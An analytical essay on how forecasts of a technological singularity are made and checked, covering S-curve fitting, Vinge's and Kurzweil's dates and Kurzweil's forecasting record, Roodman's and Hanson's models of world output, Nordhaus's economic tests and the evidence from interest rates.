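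The agency did not fit S-curves, and it describes its scenarios as the consequences of stated policies rather than as forecasts. Many readers used them as forecasts anyway and underestimated solar growth, as they would have with an S-curve whose ceiling was set too low. Panels became cheaper as factories made more of them, which created markets that had not existed at the old price. Solar installation must level off eventually because demand for electricity is finite, but knowing this did not help anyone predict when it would happen.

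### When one S-curve follows another

A technology may level off when predicted while progress continues, because another technology replaces it. Suppose new technologies arrive at equal intervals and each follows an S-curve with a ceiling ten times higher than the last. Each levels off, but their total grows about tenfold per interval and stays close to an exponential. A forecaster who fits a curve only to the current technology will predict a plateau, while one who extrapolates the total assumes that a successor will always arrive in time. Modis estimates that in a smooth succession the new process has completed 3 per cent of its growth when the old one has completed about 90 per cent. Forecasters therefore have little data about a successor until the old technology nears its ceiling.

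In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI. They fitted the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the running count of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fitted ceilings are 15, 63 and 1,665 systems, and the midpoints fall in 1957, 1993 and 2024. They conclude that AI is developing at its fastest about now and that the present wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

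The three S-curves match the past closely, with an R² of 0.9996 against 0.945 for an exponential. But Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial crashes that, like a hyperbola, speeds up towards a critical date. Its R² was 0.9995. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra constants, was also nearly equal, at 168.6 for the S-curves and 168.9 for the power law. The S-curves had a much smaller average percentage error, 3 per cent against 15, but this measure gives heavy weight to the early decades, when the counts were small. A formula with a critical date therefore fits the record that Jin and colleagues use as evidence against a singularity almost as well as the S-curves do, at least on two of their measures.

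The ceiling of the third wave is uncertain too. The data end before the curve's midpoint, at about 42 per cent of the fitted ceiling. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves for systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. For 2023, these curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve fitted to the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,255, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,743, nearly 40 per cent higher, even though both approaches fit almost the same systems. The published confidence bands do not cover this difference, because their formula resembles the one for a straight-line regression and has no term for errors in the ceilings.

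As a check, Jin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the number of AI papers on a preprint server from 2008 to 2023, and its midpoint also fell in 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Modis's bias towards low ceilings could produce a midpoint near the end of any series that was still accelerating when the data ended. Both series end in 2023, and both midpoints fall within two years of that date. Counts for 2024 and later years would be a better test, and Jin and colleagues planned to update their model every year.

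The number of well-known systems could level off while each new system became much more capable. S-curves fitted to a measure of ability, such as the length of tasks AI can complete, also have unseen ceilings. The predicted plateau also depends on no fourth wave arriving before 2040. Jin and colleagues expect another wave eventually but give no date. In their own fit, the third wave has a ceiling 26 times higher than the second, so a fourth wave could change the forecast completely.

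### What makes the forecast more reliable

Knowing the ceiling, K, from an independent source helps most. A single measurement of x then gives the share of K already reached, and that share and the initial doubling time together give the date of the turning point. Knowing that date from other evidence also helps, because it leaves fewer constants to estimate. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* gives an example from Brazil's 2015–2016 Zika outbreak. From case counts alone, the estimated final size of the outbreak settled only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. But the mosquitoes that spread the virus become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. The closer the assumed turning point was to the real one, the closer the estimated final size came to the figure from the full data.

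Such knowledge has to come from outside the fitted series. Jin and colleagues argue that data and computing power will limit the present wave of AI, because the number of internet users and the number of transistors on graphics chips will both approach saturation after 2035. But they obtained those limits by fitting more logistic curves, so the limits are open to the same errors as the original forecast. In a small outbreak, a few chance infections can decide the outcome, and *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* reports that the final size can remain highly uncertain even if the forecaster knows the rates of infection and removal perfectly.

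Measuring the growth rate directly gives earlier warning than watching the total. Epidemiologists do this by estimating the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites estimates for Wuhan of 2.35 (95 per cent range 1.15 to 4.77) on 16 January 2020 and 1.05 (0.41 to 2.39) on 31 January. The second range includes values on both sides of 1, so the estimate could not show whether the epidemic was still growing. A falling growth rate also leaves open the question Castro and colleagues raised of whether it will fall below zero or settle above it.

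Forecasters can also fit several curves to the early part of a record and score them on later data that they held back. This guards against choosing a curve only because it has enough constants to match the past, but the test has to run for long enough. *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* compares predictions for the Iranian province of Isfahan with nine months of actual data. The middle scenario matched daily hospital cases until mid-June 2020, so a test that ended then would have supported the model. In July, a larger and longer peak began, which even the bad scenario had not included.

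The earlier equations give the length of test needed to detect an S-curve. An exponential that starts at the same level and growth rate as a logistic series at 5 per cent of its ceiling is only 7 per cent higher after two initial doubling times, a gap that ordinary noise could hide. The gap is 22 per cent after three initial doubling times and 52 per cent after four, when the logistic's inflection point is only a quarter of an initial doubling time away.

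## Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The best-known modern dates for the singularity come from Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. Both extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where machines could match the human brain. Neither saw a ceiling in the data, though one rarely shows in early data. Kurzweil's forecast is easier to check because he gave specific years and the arithmetic behind them, while Vinge gave a range of years and some signs to watch for.

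### Vinge's range and his signs of approach

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "within thirty years" can be postponed indefinitely. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence, and three of them depended on hardware: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", and very close links between people and computers. The fourth was biological improvement of the human brain. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range. He did not calculate his two end dates or attach a probability to them.

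As of late 2026, the clearest of Vinge's signs of an approaching singularity is the automation of skilled work. In 1993 he cited programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design, which spared people drudgery. AI systems now also write software and translate documents. Vinge expected automation to cause true technological unemployment, with productive work left to an ever smaller elite, but most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs.

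Vinge's other signs are harder to use. There is no agreed measure of how quickly radical ideas become commonplace, so his estimate of eighteen months cannot be compared with a figure for today. He also expected the idea of the singularity to become commonplace. It is far better known than in 1993, but his essay and Kurzweil's books helped to spread it, so its popularity is weak evidence that the event is near. Vinge's forecast has four years left.

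### How Kurzweil reached 2029

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) based his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. His argument relies on one S-curve following another. Computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

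Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. At that pace, progress in the twentieth century was equivalent to about 20 years at the rate of the year 2000, and progress in the twenty-first would be equivalent to about 20,000 years. Kurzweil acknowledges that this growth never becomes infinite. He thought technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", after which growth turns explosive, but where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the graph. A "year of progress" is also hard to define, though his dates depend on computing power, which people can measure.

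To work out when computers would match the brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in calculations per second (cps). He scaled up from parts of the brain whose functions researchers had partly reproduced in software.

| Part of the brain | Computation needed (cps) | Basis for scaling up | Whole brain (cps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina | 10⁹ | The brain weighs 75,000 times as much | 10¹⁴ |
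| Locating sounds | 10¹¹ | The region has at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10⁸ | The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons | 10¹⁵ |

He adopted 10¹⁶ as a more cautious figure. Simulating the connections between neurons in detail would take about 10¹⁹, but he thought this might be necessary only for copying a particular person's mind. He regarded the agreement between the estimates as support for them. However, all three are based on regions that handle the senses or movement, and assume that the rest of the brain needs a similar amount of computation for its size.

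A personal computer in 2005 provided a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ by 2025, which requires a doubling about every ten months. Specialised chips and the unused capacity of computers on the internet could bring the date forward to about 2020. He expected the software to take roughly a decade longer, because researchers would first have to learn how the brain works. He therefore forecast that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

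The software step is the weakest part of the argument. Kurzweil reasoned that brain scanning and brain modelling were improving exponentially too. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a project that studies AI forecasts, objects that he never expressed the speed of software progress in years or compared it with that of hardware. Even if scanning improves exponentially, the necessary understanding could take much longer than a decade.

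### From human-level machines to 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity requires five more steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. Yearly spending on computing rises from just over $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the computers made in one year provide 10²⁶ cps.
4. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each also provide 10²⁶ cps.
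5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, so one year's computers provide 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil did not date the singularity to the early 2030s, when he expected computing power to match that of humans, because he thought this would not yet expand intelligence profoundly. AI Impacts questions why the threshold should be a billion times human computing power and why the earlier events would not be disruptive enough. Letters from Prometheus also finds no explanation for choosing a billion instead of a million or a trillion. Under Kurzweil's own rule, computing power grows by a factor of 1,000 in about eight years, so a millionfold threshold would move the date from 2045 to 2037 and a trillionfold threshold would move it to 2053.

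The growth rate Kurzweil assumed is a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps takes 30 doublings, and he allowed about thirteen years for them, or one every five months. He expected doubling times to keep shrinking, but in 2005 he estimated the current one at about a year. If it stayed at a year, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until about 2062.

His estimate of the brain's computing capacity matters less. Kurzweil calculated that if it were 1,000 times too low, the singularity would come about eight years later. In a later chapter, he put the delay in matching the brain at about nine years. The table starts from his accelerated hardware date of 2020 and applies a shift of eight years in either direction. It includes two versions of the 2029 forecast because he did not specify whether late hardware would also delay the software.

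| Brain's computing power (cps) | $1,000 buys one brain | Human-level AI if software arrives in 2029 anyway | Human-level AI if software follows hardware by nine years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2012 | 2029 | 2021 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2020 | 2029 | 2029 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2028 | 2029 | 2037 | 2053 |

If software develops on a separate timetable from hardware, even a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power leaves 2029 unchanged. In that case the date is a forecast about software, and the hardware calculation adds little to it. The eight-year rule also assumes that computing power doubles about every ten months. If growth were slower, the same error would shift a hardware-based date by more than eight years.

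### What happened to the hardware

Supercomputers at first matched Kurzweil's forecasts. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. Cheaper computers fell short of his 1999 forecast that a machine costing about $4,000 would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ cps by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, compares this with an Apple desktop that cost over $10,000 and performed about 10¹³ cps, less than a thousandth of the forecast speed.

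Specialised AI chips did better. Letters from Prometheus reports that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ cps in 2023, a hundredth of the amount expected for that year. The gap is nearer twentyfold against the main projection in the 2005 book, a steady rise to 10¹⁶ in 2025. The increase from 10⁹ in 2005 to 10¹⁴ in 2023 is still a doubling every thirteen months. If that pace continued, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps around 2030 and 10²⁶ around 2066. Letters from Prometheus is much more pessimistic, forecasting at most 10¹⁹ by 2045 and more probably 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶.

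Even the thirteen-month figure makes the trend look faster than it was, because the best chip of 2023 was a Google processor built for AI, which gains much of its speed by using less precise arithmetic than ordinary computers. In 2005 Kurzweil had treated specialised chips as a bonus that could bring his dates forward by eight years, but the industry needed them just to stay close to the original trend.

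Meanwhile, ordinary processors had stopped getting much faster at doing one thing after another. Intel's fastest chips ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 58-fold increase. Reaching 6.2 gigahertz took another two decades. Higher speeds need higher voltages, and power use rises with the square of the voltage, so the chips became too hot. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that Intel was turning to several slower processors on one chip. This increases total computing power, but only programs that can divide their work into parallel parts benefit fully. The work of neural networks divides well, so the stall affected AI less than much other software.

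Vinge expected that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware curves would start to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. The stall fits that timing, but heat caused it and total computing power continued to grow, so the stall is weak evidence for a future without a singularity.

### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and in interviews about it. According to Letters from Prometheus, he still stressed the falling price of computing but no longer gave numerical forecasts for it. For 2045 he now emphasised connecting the brain to AI through millions or tens of millions of channels, which would make AI an extension of a person's mind.

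The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book says intelligence will be enhanced "a millionfold" by 2045, while the 2005 book gave a billionfold for the same year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since the older one compared a year's production of computers with all human brains. Still, if Kurzweil derived the date from the threshold, a threshold 1,000 times lower should have made the date about eight years earlier. Slower hardware progress could have offset this, but nobody can check that without new hardware forecasts.

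Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has held up better. It looked early to most AI researchers when he made it, but by 2026 many people in the field considered it plausible. The result will be fairly clear, because in 2002 he agreed detailed rules for the Turing test as part of a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He expected AI to come from reverse-engineering the brain and running the result on $1,000 of hardware, but developers instead trained large models on huge collections of text, in data centres that cost vastly more. If a machine passes on time, that will support his judgement about the date more than the calculation he used to reach it.

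### The chart of ever closer milestones

Kurzweil's other argument uses a list of major events in the history of life and technology instead of hardware data. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies time by ten. The points lie near a straight line, which he takes as evidence that evolution and then technology have accelerated continuously.

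If the line rises at 45 degrees, the gap after each event is a fixed share of the time between that event and the present. If that share is one half, events fall 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity on whatever day the author counts back from. Someone who drew up a similar list in 1900 would have found that it reached infinity in 1900. The chart therefore cannot produce the date 2045, which comes from the hardware calculation.

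The line could also come from how people choose events. They remember the recent past in more detail, and a short history of everything may give as much space to the last century as to a whole geological era. Suppose a compiler picks one event from between 10 and 100 years ago, one from between 100 and 1,000, and so on, choosing at random on the logarithmic scale. About 95 per cent of the gaps from one event to the next will then be between half and all of the time from the earlier event to the present. Over nine or ten factors of ten, even these randomly chosen events look like a straight line. Evenly spaced events would give a flat line, but almost any short list that covers both the origin of life and the internet will give a sloping one.

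Kurzweil replies that the line does not depend on his own choices. He combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern with more scatter. Combining lists reduces the influence of one person's tastes, but it does not remove a bias that all the compilers share. He also appeals to common experience, arguing that little happened over a million years in the distant past, while the World Wide Web spread within a decade. Technology has clearly changed faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age, but we cannot infer from this that it will keep accelerating.

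Theodore Modis, who had condensed the lists into 28 milestones, used this kind of data to reach the opposite conclusion. In a 2002 analysis, he treated all milestones as equally important and defined importance as the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger jump in complexity. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the jumps and preferred the logistic, which implied that complexity was already growing at about its maximum rate and that its growth would soon slow.

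However, the inflection point lies near the end of the data, so it could come from the bias towards low ceilings that Modis himself warned about. Because Modis calculated complexity from the gaps between milestones, any tendency to remember recent events better also makes recent complexity look larger. Later milestones should come closer together if Kurzweil is right and further apart if Modis is, but by Modis's definition, nobody can tell how important a milestone is until the next one has arrived.

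Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits but argues that they are remote. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, and he did not expect $1,000 to buy that much computation until 2080. By that estimate, computing would not reach this physical limit before 2045. Other limits can come much sooner, as they did for processor speeds, and cost or a shortage of new ideas could also slow progress.

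### Kurzweil's forecasting record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many forecasts for 2009 and 2019. When he reviewed 147 of his forecasts in 2010, he rated 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong gave much lower ratings, according to figures in Letters from Prometheus.

| Forecasts for | Number graded | True or mostly true | Undecided or too vague | False or mostly false |
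|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the volunteers called 52 per cent of his forecasts for 2019 plainly false. They most firmly rejected his claims about virtual reality, such as the prediction that three-dimensional images in phone calls would make a distant person seem present.

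The gradings differ partly because Kurzweil interpreted his own words generously. He had forecast that people would typically carry about a dozen computers. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the 2009 results, quotes his defence that a chip with several processors contains several computers, which is not what most people mean by the word. One participant suspected that he also used "typical" for things that were merely unsurprising. Some of the volunteers may not have known about recent products, and the volunteers also split connected statements into separate forecasts, which could raise his score as well as lower it. For example, he was wrong that long-distance roads would be intelligent, but got credit for adding that local roads would still be conventional.

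People also disagree about whether to count forecasts that come true late. Many of the forecasts for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, and someone who cares mainly about the direction of technology might call them successes. Kurzweil has less reason to, given his own interest in timing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts that he began studying rates of change because technology businesses often fail through bad timing.

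The delays could reflect a fixed lag or a slower pace, because a forecast that takes twenty years to come true instead of ten is both ten years late and twice as slow as expected. If Kurzweil's forecasts always come true ten years late, the dates of 2029 and 2045 he gave in 2005 become 2039 and 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they become 2053 and 2085. His record also varies by subject. Participants in *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that his forecasts of speech recognition and machine translation did well, while he expected too much from new kinds of chip and from biology. This makes his 2029 forecast, which depends mostly on software, more plausible than his 2045 forecast, which also requires much cheaper computing and safe connections to the brain.

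## Economic growth and interest rates as evidence

Kurzweil's charts show the growth of computing power, but not whether it makes the world richer any faster. If machines took over most research and production, output should grow much faster. Investors who expected this should also demand higher interest rates, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Economists have therefore looked for signs of a singularity in the history of world output, national accounts and bond prices.

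### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation related to the 1960 one for population to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He used output rather than population because he thought it better indicated the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion in 1990 prices. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, twice the level of 2000.

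The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the growth law informally as

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is output, s measures how much the economy reinvests, δ (delta) covers steady losses or gains such as depreciation, and B measures how strongly growth speeds up as output rises. If B were zero, growth would be exponential apart from the shocks. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

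Roodman attributes the acceleration to ideas, which any number of people can use at once. Suppose output equals technology multiplied by all other inputs, and both start at 1. If the economy invests enough in one generation to double both, output rises from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds 4 to each, raising both from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

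The random shocks let the model generate many alternative histories, in which an early invention brings economic takeoff forward or a plague delays it. Roodman simulated 10,000 of these histories, starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, so the model describes the broad course of history well. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years on either side.

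Roodman's fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite, though he had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The calculation allows for random shocks, but it assumes that the fitted constants are exact and that the growth law will continue to hold.

### Slower growth since 1960

Roodman tested the model at each date by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing its forecast with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecast, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1960, output has been low relative to the forecasts, and growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest.

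The rule used earlier for population, t₀ − t = k/r, shows how much the projected date depends on the growth rate. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion ten years before it becomes infinite and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies that k is about 1.8. In 2019, with 28 years left, output on that line was growing by about 6.4 per cent a year, but actual output had grown by an average of only 3.7 per cent a year since 2000. At 3.7 per cent, the rule puts the singularity 49 years away, in 2068, and at 3 per cent it puts it 60 years away.

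Output in 2019 was only about 7 per cent below the curve. As with population, the growth rate fell behind the curve well before the total did. Roodman's model predicts growth from the size of the economy alone, without using its recent growth rate. The 2047 date therefore assumes that growth soon returns to a rate nearly twice the recent average.

Roodman leaves open whether the slowdown is permanent. Some earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which his model does not explain. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* offers an explanation based on theories in which new ideas become harder to find. Keeping growth constant then requires an exponentially growing population, so it is unsurprising that growth has not accelerated since 1880. In these theories, growth can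 accelerate if higher output leads to more people, but falling birth rates broke that link.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years. It defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, and Roodman's model gives an even chance of reaching that rate by 2043. Past output data cannot show whether AI researchers will restore the link, so any forecast of renewed acceleration must rely on evidence about AI.

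### How much depends on guesses about the distant past

Nobody measured world output in the Stone Age, so Roodman had to estimate it. He took most of his ancient population figures from the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." He assumed everyone lived at subsistence level in 10,000 BCE. To fill gaps in the income data before 1500, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This gives the wrong direction for the Black Death. Historians think average incomes in Europe rose afterwards, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

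Roodman gave older figures less weight and checked how errors would affect the result. An outside database puts the uncertainty of population estimates at 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 25 per cent for 1700. Lowering the whole series in line with these margins, most of all in the distant past, moved the median date from 2047 to 2050, and raising it moved the date to 2043. Other choices mattered more:

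| Data used | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

Raising and lowering the figures tests for errors that all go in the same direction, but not for a mistake about when growth sped up, which could make a series of sudden jumps look like a smooth curve. For most of the period, output is little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant income per person, so it adds little to the evidence from the 1960 study. The large gap between the dates for output and population comes mainly from the past century, when the two series diverged and the data were good.

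### Hanson's sequence of eras

The economist Robin Hanson had interpreted the same history as a series of jumps in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). As Roodman summarises the model, world output over two million years is the sum of several exponentials, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest one starts far too small to notice and eventually overtakes the rest. Hanson identified eras of hunting, farming and industry. In each era, output grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before and multiplied by a few hundred before the next era took over.

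If the pattern continued, a new era would begin in which output doubled within weeks or days. World output last took 19 years to double, and a hundredth of that is about 70 days. The pattern also gives a rough date for the start of this era. Output grew almost a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. If the industrial era began in 1820 and multiplies output by 200 in all, it would end around 2038 at the recent pace, or around 2063 if it multiplies output by 500.

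These dates are close to Roodman's, but they rest on only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two cases are too few to show how large the next jump is likely to be, and the starting date of an era is partly a matter of choice. Hanson himself described the evidence as weak.

The slow growth since 1960 is also unexpected under Roodman's model, which predicts that growth should have kept accelerating, but normal under Hanson's, in which growth within an era is exponential. If Hanson is right, a steady economy doesn't show that the next era is far off, because the next exponential could already be growing within it. The best place to look for it would be in whatever part of the economy is growing much faster than the rest and could come to dominate it.

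### Nordhaus's tests of the modern economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus searches modern data for signs of a singularity, which he defines as a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Computing has improved enormously for decades without having this effect. Nordhaus argues that this is because growth depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other things.

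On the demand side, growth depends on how people change their spending as information goods become cheaper. Suppose productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in the information sector and by 1 per cent elsewhere. If a tenth of spending goes to information, overall growth is 1.9 per cent. If the share rises to half, growth reaches 5.5 per cent, and it approaches 10 per cent as the share nears 100 per cent. The share rises only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, which means that a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of information goods raises the relative quantity bought by more than 1 per cent. With an elasticity below 1, spending shifts towards services whose productivity grows slowly, such as haircuts and nursing, and overall growth falls. The economist William Baumol described this process in the 1960s, and Nordhaus found that it fits the American record better than acceleration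 does.

The supply-side condition concerns firms, which can replace workers with computers and other capital. Let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In the standard production function,

capital income / labour income = constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

In effective capital, a machine that does twice the work counts as two machines. *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson's review of an early draft, describes a simulation in which σ is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive every year. The exponent is 0.2, so if effective capital per worker grows by 10 per cent a year, the income ratio rises by about 2 per cent a year. Capital's share of income takes roughly 70 years to go from one-third to two-thirds. Over that time, capital's contribution to growth doubles from 3.3 to 6.7 per cent a year, although innovation has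 not sped up. The richer economy also invests more, which speeds up the process.

If σ were below 1, capital's share would fall instead and growth would not take off. Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear in national accounts well before a takeoff. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the article, lists six.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding |
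|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls ever faster | Falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Falling slowly |
| Share of capital that is information technology | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

The list includes wages because, in this model, workers become more productive as capital grows, even while their share of total income shrinks. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near, because four of the six signs pointed away from one and the other two were moving towards it so slowly that extending their trends gave a date no earlier than 2100.

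Some of the indicators have since become more consistent with acceleration. Official figures show that US productivity in non-farm business grew by about 1.9 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, faster than the 1.5 per cent average of 2007 to 2019 but slower than the 2.8 per cent of 1947 to 1973. Labour's share of the sector's output fell to 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving a record share for capital and other non-labour income. Even if labour's share kept falling by half a percentage point a year, it would take more than a century to reach zero.

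Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Market power, rents and how statisticians treat the self-employed also affect labour's share, and productivity often rises briefly after a recession or an investment boom. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reports estimates that AI-related investment added about one percentage point to US growth in 2025, but building a data centre counts as output even if the AI it runs never raises productivity.

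Nordhaus's tests would detect a singularity that builds up across the economy over decades. They are much weaker evidence against a rapid explosion that begins in AI laboratories, because it might not appear in the national accounts until late. Extrapolating the slow rise in capital's share also assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) stays constant, although AI that could do most kinds of work would make it much easier to substitute machines for people.

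### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices could give an earlier warning, because they depend on what investors expect. The argument starts with someone deciding whether to spend a little money now or lend it for a year. Economists often assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−θ) to a person who consumes c, where θ (theta) measures how quickly its value falls as people get richer. If consumption grows at the rate g, an extra unit next year is worth e^(−θg) times as much as one today. People also discount the future at a rate ρ (rho), simply because they are impatient. A loan at the real interest rate r, meaning the rate after inflation, is just worth making when

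e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−θg) = 1, which gives r = ρ + θg

With ρ at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If everyone knew that growth would be 30 per cent, the interest rate would be 31 per cent. People would try to borrow against their future wealth, and rates would rise until enough of them were willing to lend.

A risk of extinction has a similar effect, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. A 1 per cent chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to r. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this to argue that investors who expected powerful AI soon would push up long-term real rates whether they expected it to go well or badly. Because rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets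 are badly underestimating how soon it will come. The first explanation relies on the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect what investors can know.

How strong this evidence is depends on how certain investors would have to be before rates moved. Take a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. Suppose growth is 2 per cent for the first 15 years and then either stays there or jumps to 30 per cent. The price of the bond is the average of its values in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, and gives these yields:

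| Probability of explosive growth from year 15 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A 20 per cent chance of explosive economic growth raises the bond's yield by only 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth would raise it little further, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 80 per cent of cases. For probabilities up to a half, a chance of extinction gives nearly the same yields as an equal chance of explosive growth.

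Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues published their post, and about 2.5 per cent at the end of 2025. Both yields are below the 3 per cent that the formula gives without AI, so the uncertainty in its constants changes the result at least as much as a moderate probability of explosive growth would. Yields this low are good evidence that investors as a group do not think explosive growth within 30 years is almost certain, but investors could still believe it has a one-in-five chance.

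The rise of about a percentage point fits growing expectations of AI, but there were other reasons for rates to rise, including large government deficits. Haver Analytics describes estimates of the neutral real rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains an economy, for eleven advanced economies. The average estimate fell for about 25 years, to slightly below zero after the financial crisis, and has recovered to roughly 1.2 per cent. The fall happened while computers were spreading through the economy, which shows how easily other forces can hide an effect of technology. Research is also divided on whether faster growth goes with higher rates. Chow and colleagues found that it does across countries when they used medium-term real rates, but several earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship.

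Markets may also fail to reflect what the best-informed people believe. A trader who expects rates to soar can bet against long-term bonds, but may have to pay to hold the position for years before other investors agree. The winnings would be worthless if AI brings extinction and would matter little if it brings abundance. Few people have both the conviction and the money to move a market as large as the one for US government debt.

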